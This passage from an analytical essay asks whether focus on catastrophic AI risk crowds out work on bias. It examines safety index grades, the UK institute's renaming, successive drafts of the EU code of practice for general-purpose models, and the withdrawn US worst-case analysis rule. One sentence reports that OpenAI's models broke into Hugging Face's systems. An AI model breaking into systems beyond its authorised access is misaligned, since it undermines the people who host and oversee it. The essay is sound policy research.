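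Counting the pages or tests for each subject in successive cards from one company would be more direct. But a section on weapons might grow because the tests became harder, or because a law or the EU's code required more detail, without the section on bias getting any worse. Capability results also take up space. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), nearly all leading developers report results on capability tests, such as SWE-bench for programming, but they report far less on tests of responsible AI. If these documents now give less space to bias, programming results are as plausible a cause as bioweapons tests.

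One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers complained, much as the critics do, that companies defined dangerous capabilities too narrowly and that their focus was "out of touch with the reality of risks (including death)". Families have sued OpenAI and Google over suicides that they blame on chatbots. A company can test a model thoroughly for help with nerve agents and give too little attention to how it responds to a desperate teenager. That would be a serious failure of priorities, but it would not show that the nerve-agent tests caused the neglect.

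### Whether firms good at one are worse at the other

The index grades current harms and existential safety separately. The table also includes each company's average score for reporting on bias, taken from Reuel and colleagues' data.

| Company | Current harms | Existential safety | Bias reporting (0 to 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B− | D+ | 1.22 |
| OpenAI | C | D+ | 1.47 |
| Google DeepMind | C | D | 2.00 |
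| Meta | D− | F | 1.50 |
| Z.ai | C− | F | 0.29 |
| Alibaba Cloud | C− | F | 0.00 |
| xAI | F | F | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek | D− | F | 1.00 |
| Mistral | F | F | 0.27 |

Companies with higher grades for existential safety also tended to have higher grades for current harms. When the grades are converted to numbers on the American grading scale, the correlation is about 0.75, where 1 would be a perfect match. A negative correlation would mean that companies with higher grades in one area tended to have lower grades in the other.

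The grade for current harms, however, is a poor measure of discrimination. Its nine indicators include four sets of safety benchmarks, watermarking, user privacy, military work and the handling of serious incidents, and they cover fairness mainly through the benchmarks. One reviewer called the grade "not a fully representative assessment of current harm", and the Future of Life Institute itself says the grade probably understates the extent of harm. The bias reporting scores in the last column of the table are therefore a useful check. The three companies with a passing grade in existential safety averaged 1.56 for bias reporting, and the other six averaged 0.51.

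Nine companies is a very small sample, and a positive correlation between companies can hide a trade-off within each one. Suppose one firm has 100 people working on safety and another has ten, and both split them equally between bias and weapons. The larger firm will do better on both, and will stay well ahead even if it moves 20 people from bias to weapons and its work on bias suffers. The index therefore shows that some companies take harm of every kind more seriously than others, but not what a company gives up when it takes on more work on catastrophic risk.

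Following one company's grades from year to year would help more, but the 2026 edition added two current-harms indicators, covering incidents and military use, so a change in that grade may reflect the new indicators. With these additions, an organisation founded out of concern about large-scale risks now uses nine indicators for current harms and four for existential safety, although each subject counts for a sixth of the overall grade.

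No company scored higher on existential safety than on current harms. Reviewers thought that even the leading companies lacked an explicit strategy for controlling very advanced AI. The two subjects have different standards, so the grades do not prove that companies neglect catastrophe more. But they do not fit well with the idea that preparing for catastrophe has diverted companies' effort from present harms.

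### The UK institute that stopped focusing on bias

Critics have a clearer example in the UK government's AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute. Computer Weekly reported that the government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech and would concentrate on the most serious risks. Kyle (2025) wrote to a parliamentary committee that these included chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

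It is less clear how much work on bias stopped. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reports that Kyle insisted the institute's work "won't change", even as the department announced the narrower focus. Both statements could be true if the institute had done little work on bias before. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, was among the experts who objected.

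The institute's new remit left out bias but still covered fraud and child sexual abuse, which are present harms with many victims. The government separated crime and national security from discrimination, and did not simply choose distant dangers over present ones. Critics, however, read the change as a case of an institute for catastrophic risk covering bias only until more dramatic dangers displaced it.

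Politics is a plausible reason for drawing the line there. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle said the institute's staff were "not deciding what counts as bias or discrimination" and were scientists, not politicians. He mentioned freedom of speech in the same passage. This suggests that the government, much like the developer who told Reuel and colleagues that companies downplay bias, saw the subject as controversial, and thought a technical body should avoid it. A minister with that view might have dropped bias even if nobody had warned about extinction.

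Others saw a turn towards defence. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* points to the UK institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and to a series of deals to use advanced models in national security. The government also had economic aims. The technology department's press release (DSIT, 2025) linked the change to a plan to use AI for national renewal and announced it alongside a partnership with Anthropic.

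Cost could also have been a factor. If the institute had a fixed budget, dropping bias would have freed staff to test whether models can help with weapons and cyberattacks. That would count as dilution even if politics determined which subject was dropped. If the budget was growing, or if hardly anyone there worked on bias, the name change would have moved very little money or time. Comparing the institute's staffing and published research on bias before and after February 2025 would help distinguish these explanations. Comparing the institute with public bodies that kept bias in their remit would help separate the effect of British politics from that of the general rise of interest in catastrophic risk.

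## The drafting of the EU code for general-purpose AI models

The UK government changed its institute's remit in a single announcement, but the EU took nine months to write its code of practice for general-purpose AI models. The drafters published each version, so readers can trace how the treatment of discrimination changed. The November 2024 version would have required every company that signed the code to assess the risk of discrimination. The March 2025 version made this assessment optional, and the final text of July 2025 partly restored the requirement.

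The AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risk. The Act's definition of that term covers effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, which leaves open what a developer should examine first. The European Commission appointed independent experts to work this out, and nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities and campaign groups took part. Signing is voluntary, but as ALLAI's *GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) explains, the code is the default way for developers to show that they comply. (GPAI stands for general-purpose AI.)

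The experts had also paid attention to present harms. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist known for warning about catastrophic risk, chaired one of the working groups on safety. Anka Reuel, who led the study of developers' bias reporting described in the previous section, was a vice-chair of another.

### How discrimination left the required list

*First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2024) listed six risks that every signatory had to treat as systemic: cyberattacks, mass-casualty weapons, loss of control, automated AI research, large-scale manipulation and large-scale illegal discrimination. Discrimination therefore had the same status as nuclear weapons, but the draft said only that signatories "may" add large-scale privacy violations. The drafters had not yet decided how to treat AI-generated sexual images of children or of adults who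 had not consented.

The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* followed in December. The drafters made automated AI research part of the risk of losing human oversight, which left five required risks. Discrimination was still among them, now with examples, such as a model whose bias carries over into the many products other companies build with it. Privacy moved up a little, because signatories had to consider it, along with the sexual images, when they looked for further systemic risks. Torchio and Goodger (2025), in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, a brief from the Brussels think tank European Policy Centre, write that this draft made large-scale discrimination optional, but the draft lists discrimination as a required risk.

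The second draft also explained how the drafters chose the risks. They looked for harms that could happen quickly, set off other harms or be hard to reverse, and for cases in which a few people could do great damage. These criteria fit an engineered pandemic better than biased hiring software, which harms people one application at a time. But the drafters also considered whether international frameworks recognised a risk and whether developers had ways to assess it. Discrimination does well on both points, and it stayed on the list when all the criteria were considered together.

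In March 2025, the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025) dropped discrimination from the list of required risks, which now covered mass-casualty weapons, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The optional list included discrimination and risks to privacy, freedom of expression and the environment, as well as sexual images of children (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional*, 2025). Signatories had to define risk tiers, or levels of danger, only for the required risks, so a company would have had to decide in advance how much help with a biological weapon was unacceptable, but not how much discrimination.

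The table shows where the two best-documented rights risks stood in each version.

| Version | Number of risks every signatory must assess | Discrimination | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 6 | Required | Signatories may add it |
| December 2024 | 5 | Required | Signatories must consider adding it |
| March 2025 | 4 | Optional | Optional |
| July 2025 (final) | 4 | Signatories must consider it, and assess it if they find it systemic | Same as discrimination |

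### Why the drafters made rights risks optional

The drafters' main reason was legal. The Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, which are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The drafters read this as covering only risks that come from what the most advanced models can do. Helping a novice make a nerve agent would count if weaker models could not do it, but unfairly sorting job applications probably would not, because much simpler software has done it for years.

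On this reading, a harm's long record counts against it. Researchers have documented discrimination well because ordinary systems keep causing it, so it is not specific to the most advanced ones. Critics of catastrophic-risk questions usually conclude the opposite, that documented harms should come first because the evidence for them is better.

The chairs kept the same interpretation after the final text was published. In a statement included in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of that part of the code, they call this link to frontier capabilities the core of the Act's definition. They had written the chapter assuming that only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it.

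Their other reason was that different laws already dealt with rights. The third draft described the optional risks as serious but "better addressed" by the Act's rules on AI systems and by three other EU laws on data protection, online platforms and digital markets. A related argument was that harm to rights becomes clearer once a model is part of a product, so the companies that build the products are better placed to assess it.

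The drafters also cared about making the code easy to follow. *Civil society's urgent warning*, a joint letter that 16 organisations and individuals sent to the Commission in late March 2025, quotes an online explainer in which the drafters defended a safety framework that "many companies are already using". The letter says that only one of the company frameworks the drafters mentioned made a serious attempt to cover human rights and child abuse images, and that Meta's and Google's left out bias. A code modelled on these frameworks would be easy for companies to adopt but would have the same gaps.

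### Objections to the legal reading

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, published the most detailed reply a week after the third draft. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) argues that the drafters read the Act too narrowly. One of the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, names bias, discrimination and loss of privacy as examples of systemic risk. Under the Act, systemic risk also grows with a model's reach as well as its abilities, so a small, familiar bias matters more in a model used in 10,000 products than in one used in ten.

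The Commission may set aside a technical standard that neglects fundamental rights and write its own rules instead. CDT also argues that it would be strange to accept a code that neglected them in the same way.

CDT thinks some discrimination belongs on the list even by the drafters' own criteria. It cites research on African-American English in which larger models handled the dialect better but also showed more prejudice against its speakers. If greater ability brings a subtler kind of bias, that bias is at least partly a product of advanced capabilities. This is a good answer to the claim that discrimination has nothing to do with frontier AI, but it covers only one kind of prejudice and would not put every biased decision a model might make on the list.

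The Act's wording partly supports each side. "Specific" is a strong word, and the code's drafters took it from the Act. But a reading that excludes the recital's own examples is hard to accept. The Act's lead negotiators wrote to the Commission that systemic risks could also result from wide use, not only from a model's most advanced abilities. Their letter is useful evidence of what they meant, but it cannot change what the law says.

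These objections come from fewer independent voices than the number of documents suggests. CDT's European office, where Lazaro Cabrera works, signed the joint letter, as did Harris. Caroli, who wrote the article with them, had worked on the AI Act as a European Parliament adviser. They knew the law unusually well, but they also had a stake in how the Commission interpreted it.

### Gaps in the other laws

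CDT examined each law that the drafters expected to cover rights risks and found that none would reliably make a model's developer assess those risks.

| Law | What it requires | The gap for general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 27 | Deployers assess effects on rights | Only public bodies and some private firms have to do it |
| AI Act, Article 9 | Providers of high-risk systems manage risks, including risks to rights | They need not deal with risks they cannot reduce through their own system's design or information |
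| AI Act, Article 10 | Providers of high-risk systems examine their data for bias | It reaches a model's developer only if that company also provides the high-risk system |
| General Data Protection Regulation | Organisations limit and protect personal data | Regulators decide case by case whether a model is anonymous and so outside the law |
| Digital Services Act | Very large platforms and search engines assess risks to rights | It applies only to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU |
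| Digital Markets Act | Dominant "gatekeeper" companies follow competition rules | It contains no duty to assess effects on rights |

Suppose a small firm builds a recruitment tool on another company's model, and the model marks down applicants who write in a certain dialect. The firm can test its tool and may notice the pattern, but it cannot retrain the model, and the code's third draft gave it little right to know what data the developer had used. The developer could correct the bias for every product built on the model at once, but the third draft let it decide whether to look for the bias.

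The Ada Lovelace Institute compares general-purpose models to car engines. Regulators set safety standards for the engine, which saves them from certifying every car that contains it. The comparison works well for bias that comes from training data, but less well for harm that depends on how one office uses a model, as when a benefits department gives rejected applicants no way to appeal. The model's developer knows nothing about that department, so an Article 27 assessment is the better place to address the harm.

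CDT shows that the other laws leave gaps, but not that discrimination would go unexamined everywhere. For example, a company that sells high-risk hiring software has its own duties under the Act. The objection is strongest for products outside the high-risk categories, where the Act may require no assessment of rights.

The joint letter also raises a problem with outside scrutiny. Under the third draft, independent assessors had to examine only the risks the developer had identified. If a developer left out discrimination, the assessors' instructions would not have covered it either, so more time or better assessors would not fix this kind of dilution.

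### The complaint from Hugging Face

Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2025) makes nearly the opposite complaint. It accepts cyber offence as a required risk because developers can describe specific attacks, measure a model's ability to carry them out and reduce that ability. It says the other three risks do not belong on the list.

On weapons, they cited a study that found no immediate risk from current models and called for better ways to study future ones. On manipulation, they saw no convincing evidence that more advanced models made misinformation on platforms much worse, and they objected that companies could define "harmful" and "manipulation" for themselves. They considered loss of control closer to science fiction than to a plausible hazard.

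Their practical worry was that, without an agreed method, nobody could prove they had assessed a risk properly. A large company could still try to comply by producing a long document that seemed relevant, but a small team that published its work and relied on shared scientific methods could not. They suggested moving the disputed risks, including mass-casualty weapons, to the optional list, where the draft had put discrimination, until the next review two years later.

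Hugging Face has a commercial interest in light rules for open models, but its argument about evidence still deserves an answer, and the final code partly provides one. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires tests of what a model can do, with trained evaluators and enough time, and allows risk estimates in words or numbers. A developer can therefore report how much a model helps a novice with a laboratory task without claiming to know the probability of an attack.

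The remark about science fiction is less convincing now that OpenAI's models have broken into Hugging Face's own systems. The break-in gives developers a real case to study, which Hugging Face's staff had said was missing, although it was not the catastrophe the code is meant to prevent.

In comments on the first draft, Hugging Face staff also noted that the list of risks left out large technical failures, like the worldwide outage that a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike caused in 2024. People arguing over whether present or future harms should come first can overlook such failures, because they are neither rights violations in the usual sense nor attacks by a rogue model. The final text mentions risks to critical infrastructure, but only among the examples that signatories have to consider.

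### What the final code requires

An appendix to the final code lists four "specified systemic risks", the same four as in the third draft. Every signatory must identify and assess these, regardless of how likely it thinks they are. Torchio and Goodger, however, write that the final text no longer distinguishes between systemic risks, and they welcome the change.

For all other risks, signatories must follow a process. An example shows how it would work for a company that is about to release a model which employers will use to sort job applications:

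1. The company lists risks that could be systemic. It has to draw on the code's examples, which include non-discrimination, privacy, public mental health and child abuse images. Unfair treatment of applicants should therefore go on the list.
2. It examines the nature and sources of each risk. The code names "discriminatory bias" as one possible source and the number of users as another.
3. It decides whether the risk is systemic. The risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, have a significant effect on the EU market, and be able to spread widely through products that use the model.
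4. If the answer is yes, the company describes how the harm could come about, tests the model, estimates the harm's probability and severity, and decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The company can go straight to the fourth step for biological weapons, but for discrimination it could stop at the third by arguing that older models are biased too. The test that made discrimination optional in March remains in the July version, but the company must now look for the risk before dismissing it. It must also describe its search in a report to the EU's AI Office, which could object.

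Under the code, signatories always assess catastrophic risks but assess risks to rights only if the screening selects them, which is the reverse of a tiered assessment.

Torchio and Goodger are right that once a company has identified a rights risk as systemic, it must analyse that risk much as it would a weapons risk, and may not release the model unless it judges the risk acceptable. The remaining difference is small. Companies must define risk tiers for the four specified risks, but may use other criteria for rights risks if tiers would be unsuitable. The brief also recommends adding discrimination to the appendix in a future revision, although the appendix already mentions it among both the examples of risks and their sources. The useful change would be to add discrimination to the four risks that every signatory must assess.

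A company has some reason to stop at the third step. According to Samwald and colleagues, evaluators should have at least 20 business days for most systemic risks and testing methods, so a fifth identified risk could mean another month of specialist work and, in many cases, outside evaluators. The company itself decides whether discrimination is a systemic risk, and it avoids this work if it concludes that it isn't.

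The rules on serious incidents cover rights more firmly. A signatory must report a serious infringement of EU rules on fundamental rights within 15 days of learning that its model was involved, even if it had not identified the risk beforehand. The deadline is two days for a lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. These deadlines also rank harms, but mainly by how quickly they need a response, which is easier to justify than leaving one of them out.

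The code also mentions rights under harmful manipulation, one of the four required risks, which includes exploiting people because of legally protected characteristics such as race or sex. A developer must therefore give discrimination some attention, but it could test whether its model can manipulate elderly voters without ever testing whether the model rejects qualified applicants.

### What signatories have reported

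According to Torchio and Goodger, by September 2025 most Western developers of general-purpose models had publicly supported the code or said they would sign it, and only one of the largest companies had refused. The public still has little information about how signatories treat rights risks. Signatories send full reports to the AI Office but need to publish only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. There is no known public count of how many have identified discrimination or privacy as systemic risks.

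The late rise in bias reporting described in the previous section happened in the same quarter that the code came out and the Act's duties for these models began. But the rise is based on very few reports, and the data also include developers that never signed the code.

Signatories meet in a taskforce that the Commission runs. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* describes the taskforce's third meeting, where companies discussed how to predict when models would reach dangerous capabilities and how to identify harmful manipulation. Manipulation is one of the four required risks, so the agenda is consistent with the worry that companies spend their time on what the code makes compulsory. This is weak evidence, because it covers only one meeting and the taskforce may have discussed rights at others.

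The AI Office could settle much of this by publishing the number of companies whose reports identified a systemic risk to rights. If ten out of 12 did, the screening would be working as intended, but if none did, the final text would differ from the third draft mainly in wording.

### When Article 27 takes effect

The drafters' second reason, that other laws would cover rights, has since weakened. Article 27 assessments were due to start in August 2026, but EU lawmakers have postponed them to December 2027. The duty to assess systemic risk has applied since August 2025. SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), a notice from a technology law society, explains that the AI Office could enforce that duty from 2026 for new models and from 2027 for older ones.

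Developers therefore had to start assessing the risks of weapons and loss of control 28 months before a benefits office has to assess how its software affects claimants' rights. Until then, people who rely on the drafters' division of labour have only the developers' assessments.

The drafters could not have known about the delay in March 2025, and it is poor evidence that attention to catastrophic risk displaced attention to rights. Lawmakers presented the 2026 changes as a way to simplify the Act. A pause had also come up the year before, but Torchio and Goodger report that the Commission had considered one only in case the technical standards for the Act ran into trouble. Late standards would have delayed the rules whether or not anyone had raised the risk of extinction.

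### Lobbying and other explanations

Industry pressure is the most obvious alternative to the explanation that catastrophic risks crowded out discrimination. Torchio and Goodger describe companies that threatened not to sign, and cite the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, which found that industry had privileged access to meetings with the Commission and special workshops. Experts in the working groups said the process started to become less transparent around the time of the third draft. The joint letter expressed fear that the chairs were under "huge pressure" to shorten the code so that more companies would sign.

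The timing only partly fits. Torchio and Goodger's source for the companies' threats dates from February 2025, a month before assessing discrimination risks became optional. Their source for pressure from the US government dates from late April, so that pressure may have come too late to affect the third draft. Lobbying continued until the final text came out in July, yet that text gave risks to rights more weight than the previous draft did. Protests from campaigners and the Act's negotiators probably had some effect.

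An explanation based on lobbying must also account for why the four remaining risks were kept. Tests for biological weapons need scarce specialists, so a company that only wanted less work would have opposed them first, as Hugging Face's staff did. The joint letter's point about company frameworks suggests an answer. The largest developers had already promised to test for such dangers, so a rule requiring it added little work for them, while a rule on discrimination would have meant new work and possibly embarrassing results. This explanation resembles the critics' argument about which dangers companies prefer to discuss.

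The legal reading cannot explain the timing either. The Act's definition of systemic risk did not change between November 2024, when discrimination was on the required list, and March 2025, when it was not. The drafters may have studied the definition more closely, since the first draft invited comments on what should count as systemic. They received 354 responses to that draft and 336 to the next. But they accepted the legal argument only in the third round, so people who liked its result may have influenced them.

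Catastrophic risks do not seem to have crowded discrimination out directly. No new danger apparently took its place, and the drafters do not seem to have complained that the list was too long for companies to manage. The four risks that remained had been there in some form from the beginning, and discrimination was listed with them for two drafts. The number of required risks fell in every draft until the final one, which kept all four. Strictly speaking, this is not dilution, because nobody added catastrophic-risk questions to a document about present harms.

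One industry paper, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* (in the German parliament's register of lobbyists), warned that overly complex provisions would use up "finite risk management resources". Critics of catastrophic-risk questions make the same argument to protect work on discrimination. The argument is not very persuasive here from either side, because the chairs expected the safety chapter to apply to at most 15 companies, including some of the richest in the world.

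Capacity is a more serious problem for the regulator. The chairs recommended that the AI Office expand the staff who implement the Act to 200, with 100 in its AI safety unit. Half the staff would work in a unit that mainly deals with the most advanced models, while the office also helps with the rules on rights assessments. The safety unit could examine discrimination too, but that would depend on companies identifying discrimination as a systemic risk.

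Concern about catastrophe did influence the outcome, but less directly. Lawmakers wrote special duties for the most capable models, and the drafters then chose risks by how closely each depended on those models' newest abilities. Under that rule, drafters can easily include a new and frightening harm but must justify including a familiar one each time. This is the framing problem described in the section on crowding out, but here it affected the people who wrote the list rather than an assessor, so present harms lost rank before anyone filled in a form.

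Without the concern about advanced models, however, the code might have had no safety chapter, and it would then not have required developers to look for discrimination. Not everyone worried about catastrophe wanted rights left out. The Future Society and Pour Demain, two groups that work on risks from advanced AI, signed the joint letter. Torchio and Goodger thank experts from Pour Demain and the Future of Life Institute for their help with a brief that calls for more attention to discrimination. Those experts may not have agreed with every recommendation, but their help suggests that the two camps were not simply opposed.

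## The worst-case analysis rule in US environmental law

In 1986, US environmental regulators withdrew a rule requiring federal agencies to analyse the worst harm a project might cause, because they thought it wasted effort on speculation. AI impact assessments partly descend from environmental ones, so the withdrawal is a useful precedent for adding a question about catastrophe to them. The EU's drafters, by contrast, kept catastrophic risks compulsory and let companies screen out discrimination.

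The National Environmental Policy Act, which President Nixon signed in 1970, requires federal agencies to write an environmental impact statement before any major action that would significantly affect the environment. In 1977 President Carter told the Council on Environmental Quality, part of the president's executive office, to issue binding regulations on these statements. Carter wanted less paperwork and more attention to "real environmental issues". The Council issued the regulations in November 1978, including the worst-case rule at 40 CFR 1502.22.

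### What the rule required

The rule applied when an agency lacked information about a significant environmental harm. The agency had to take up to four steps:

1. It disclosed that the information was missing.
2. It obtained any information essential to choosing between alternatives, unless the cost was exorbitant.
3. If the cost was too high, or nobody knew how to get important information, it weighed the need for the project against the possible harm.
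4. If it then went ahead, it included a worst-case analysis and indicated how probable the worst case was.

The rule applied when information was missing, whatever the size of the harm. *Worst Case Analysis* (Masterman, 1989) describes an example from the Council's 1981 guidance in which a cooling-water plant might suck in an unknown number of young fish. The agency had to consider the possible loss of the whole fishery, which would be serious but far smaller than the catastrophes in the AI debate.

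Some people who commented on the draft rule in 1978 feared that it would put too much emphasis on remote dangers, so the Council added the requirement to indicate probability.

### Supertankers in Galveston Bay

An appeals court first interpreted the rule in a dispute over oil tankers in Galveston Bay, Texas. The bay was a nursery for wildlife and a busy shipping route. Fish that spent part of their lives there supported 98% of the state's commercial fishing industry. Tankers averaging 50,000 deadweight tons, a measure of how much a ship can carry, made over 2,000 trips a year through its channels. In 1978 Galveston's port authority and a private company proposed deepening the channels and building a terminal for supertankers of up to 320,000 tons.

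The Army Corps of Engineers, which had to approve the work, finished its impact statement in September 1979 and issued permits the following July. The Corps had estimated the probability of a spill, modelled how the oil would spread and described the likely damage. But the model covered only an average spill over 24 hours. The Corps still concluded that any substantial spill would have a minor impact on the bay, though local damage might be severe.

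The Sierra Club, an environmental group, and four other plaintiffs sued because they wanted the Corps to study what would happen if a supertanker lost its entire cargo in the bay. In *Sierra Club v. Sigler* (1982), a trial judge in the Southern District of Texas upheld the impact statement without such a study. The judge accepted that the 24-hour model could not support a conclusion about any spill, but called a worst-case analysis guesswork.

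In *Sierra Club v. Sigler* (1983), the Fifth Circuit reversed this part of the decision. Both sides agreed that a total loss was possible and could be catastrophic, and that nobody could reliably model such a spill beyond the first 24 hours. The court held that the rule existed for exactly this situation. The low probability of the accident did not excuse the Corps from doing the analysis, although the Corps could consider it when deciding on the permits.

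The judges also limited speculation by requiring a worst-case analysis to start from a base of information, such as the known tides and currents in the bay. Projections from that base did not have to meet the same standard as the rest of the statement. Once the Corps had added the analysis, it could still issue the permits.

### Why the Council replaced the rule

In August 1983 the Council proposed guidance that would have let agencies leave out harms with an extremely low probability. Yost (1983), in *Don't Gut Worst Case Analysis*, objected that this would defeat the rule's purpose. Yost argued that nobody would build a nuclear plant with a 60% chance of melting down within ten years, so analyzing catastrophes is useful mainly when they are improbable. Yost, who had led the drafting of the 1978 regulations, added that nuclear regulators had long treated the most severe class of reactor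 accident as too improbable to occur, until one occurred at Three Mile Island. The Council withdrew the proposal in February 1984.

Later that year, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, made the rule more demanding. It ordered the Bureau of Land Management, which sprayed herbicides on forests in Oregon, to write a worst-case analysis that assumed the herbicides caused cancer. The bureau called this pure guesswork because it knew of no credible data to support the assumption. According to Masterman, the Environmental Protection Agency had approved the herbicides, but nobody had conclusive data on a safe dose.

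The Council proposed a replacement in August 1985 and explained why in the Federal Register (1985), the US government's official journal. It argued that an agency can always make a worst-case scenario worse by adding another assumption. The Galveston tanker, for instance, could lose its cargo during a hurricane, and the oil could then catch fire beside a refinery. Paul Slovic, a psychologist and expert on risk perception, had told the Council that nobody knew how to do a worst-case analysis. The Council also thought the Ninth Circuit had abandoned the "rule of reason", the courts' principle that agencies need not discuss remote and highly speculative consequences.

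The Council's remaining reason is the closest to the dilution argument. It wrote that lawsuits forced agencies to devote "substantial time and resources" to analyses that decision-makers did not find useful, and that this diverted the whole process from its purpose. Critics of catastrophic-risk questions fear the same effects when an assessor has limited time.

The final version, published in April 1986 (Federal Register, 1986), still required agencies to disclose missing information and to obtain it when the cost was reasonable. It changed what they had to do when they could not obtain it.

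| Subject | 1978 rule | 1986 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Method | A worst-case analysis | A summary of credible scientific evidence, and an evaluation using generally accepted methods |
| Low-probability catastrophes | Covered, however remote | Covered if credible scientific evidence supports the analysis, and it is reasonable and not "pure conjecture" |
| Probability of the harm | The agency must indicate it | Optional |
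| Weighing the project against the risk | While writing the statement | After completing it |

Agencies therefore still had to consider unlikely catastrophes. The Council argued that the new rule would do more to prevent disasters like the 1984 Bhopal gas leak, because agencies would concentrate on harms they had scientific reason to expect. But the rule made it optional to indicate how probable a catastrophe was, which removed the safeguard the Council had added in 1978 to stop agencies from giving remote dangers too much weight.

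### Objections to the change

A minority of commenters strongly opposed the proposal. Some said the change would weaken environmental protection. The Council replied that the new approach was "less sensational" but more careful, and would lead to better decisions. Others suspected that agencies disliked worst-case analyses because they did not want to admit the harm their favoured projects might do. One accused the Council of giving in to pressure from agencies that had faced lawsuits. The Council said the method was flawed but did not claim that the analyses were impossible. It also said the new rule would give reluctant agencies no loophole.

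The Council did change its position on what triggers the rule. In 1985 it had described scientific credibility as the threshold for applying it. In 1986 it agreed with a commenter that missing information was the trigger, and that credibility was the standard for the evidence an agency then used. An agency therefore could not avoid the rule just by calling a danger speculative. It had to disclose what information was missing and show what scientists knew, including credible views it disagreed with.

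Another commenter asked the Council to require analysis of probable but less severe harms as well as improbable catastrophes. The Council answered that agencies already had to analyse probable harms in the main section on environmental consequences. The worst-case rule never replaced that section, so agencies could have neglected ordinary harms only by putting less time or care into it.

### Whether ordinary impacts had suffered

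The Council did not show that worst-case analysis had led agencies to neglect other harms. Neither its 1985 proposal nor its final rule included a count of impact statements with weaker sections on water, wildlife or air quality, or an estimate of the hours agencies spent on worst cases. Before proposing the change, the Council had asked the public five questions, including how to handle uncertainty and whether "worst case" was the right term, but it did not ask whether agencies had neglected other harms. In the final rule, it attributed the change to its own "perception" that the requirement was unproductive.

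The Council relied largely on complaints from agencies and others. It received 161 responses to its questions, including 68 from business and industry, 33 from public interest groups and 23 from federal agencies. Most respondents saw problems with the rule, but the Council did not publish a breakdown of which groups objected. Businesses and federal agencies, which together sent more than half the responses, had an interest in less work and fewer lawsuits. Their complaints could still be true, and Slovic's criticism of the method did not depend on such an interest.

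Masterman, a former government lawyer who supported the change, makes the link to ordinary harms more explicit than the Council did. Masterman lists several criticisms of the rule, including that agencies complied with it at the expense of "other potentially useful environmental studies", but does not name a study that an agency dropped.

Yost's figures suggest that the total burden was small. Agencies filed 1,033 impact statements in 1981, including drafts and supplements, for fewer than 500 projects. Opponents filed 114 lawsuits under the Act that year, but courts published fewer than five decisions on worst-case analysis in the rule's first four years. Yost was defending a rule he had helped to write, and his figures predate the 1984 herbicide decision. They also leave out agencies that wrote long analyses to avoid being sued. The burden could still be heavy for agencies that lost in court.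 The Ninth Circuit halted the Forest Service's herbicide spraying because the agency's worst-case analysis was inadequate.

The Galveston case shows that an agency could neglect ordinary harms even when it had not written a worst-case analysis. The Corps had counted the economic benefits of bulk cargo ships using the deeper channels but, according to the Sierra Club, had not analysed the ships' environmental effects, an imbalance the trial judge recognised. One impact statement is little evidence of how often this happened, but researchers could compare the sections on ordinary harms in statements from before and after the 1986 change. If the rule had caused dilution, those sections should have improved most at agencies that had been writing worst-case analyses.

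### A ski resort reaches the Supreme Court

The Ninth Circuit continued to require worst-case analyses after 1986. It reasoned that the Council's 1978 rule had merely written down what earlier court decisions required, so the Council could not remove the duty.

The matter was settled by a dispute over a ski resort in Washington state. In an impact statement of almost 150 pages, the Forest Service predicted that development around the resort might shrink the local mule deer herd by 15%. The state's game department thought the loss could exceed 50%. The Ninth Circuit held that if the Forest Service could not get enough information for a reasoned estimate, it had to analyse the worst case.

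In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), the Supreme Court unanimously held that earlier decisions had required agencies to describe harms despite uncertainty, but not to do so through a worst-case analysis. The Council on Environmental Quality could therefore replace the worst-case rule. The Court accepted its explanation that the rule had distorted decisions by "overemphasizing highly speculative harms".

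The justices were deciding whether to defer to the Council. They took the explanation from its notices and did not examine whether other harms had received less attention, so that phrase is not a finding of dilution. The deer also complicate the comparison with AI, because a smaller herd was an ordinary, expected harm of uncertain size, and a worst-case analysis would have directed more attention to it.

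### What happened to the regulations

The 2012 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations still contained the 1986 clause on catastrophes. Aagaard notes in *A Functional Approach to Risks and Uncertainties Under NEPA* that the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill had by then led some environmentalists and legal scholars to call for more worst-case analysis.

In January 2025 President Trump revoked Carter's order, and the Council on Environmental Quality concluded that it might have no power to bind other agencies without the order. The Council's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2025) took all its regulations on impact statements out of the federal code on 11 April. Its final rule of the same title (2026) confirmed the removal the following January, after about 108,000 public submissions, most of them form letters. The decision was about legal authority,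 so it provides no evidence for or against asking about catastrophes. The Act still requires impact statements, and many agencies have rewritten their own procedures for them.

The final rule also quotes a 2025 Supreme Court decision describing how fear of lawsuits led agencies to take ever more time and write ever longer statements. Removing the worst-case rule nearly four decades earlier had evidently not solved the problem of long statements.

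### What carries over to AI forms

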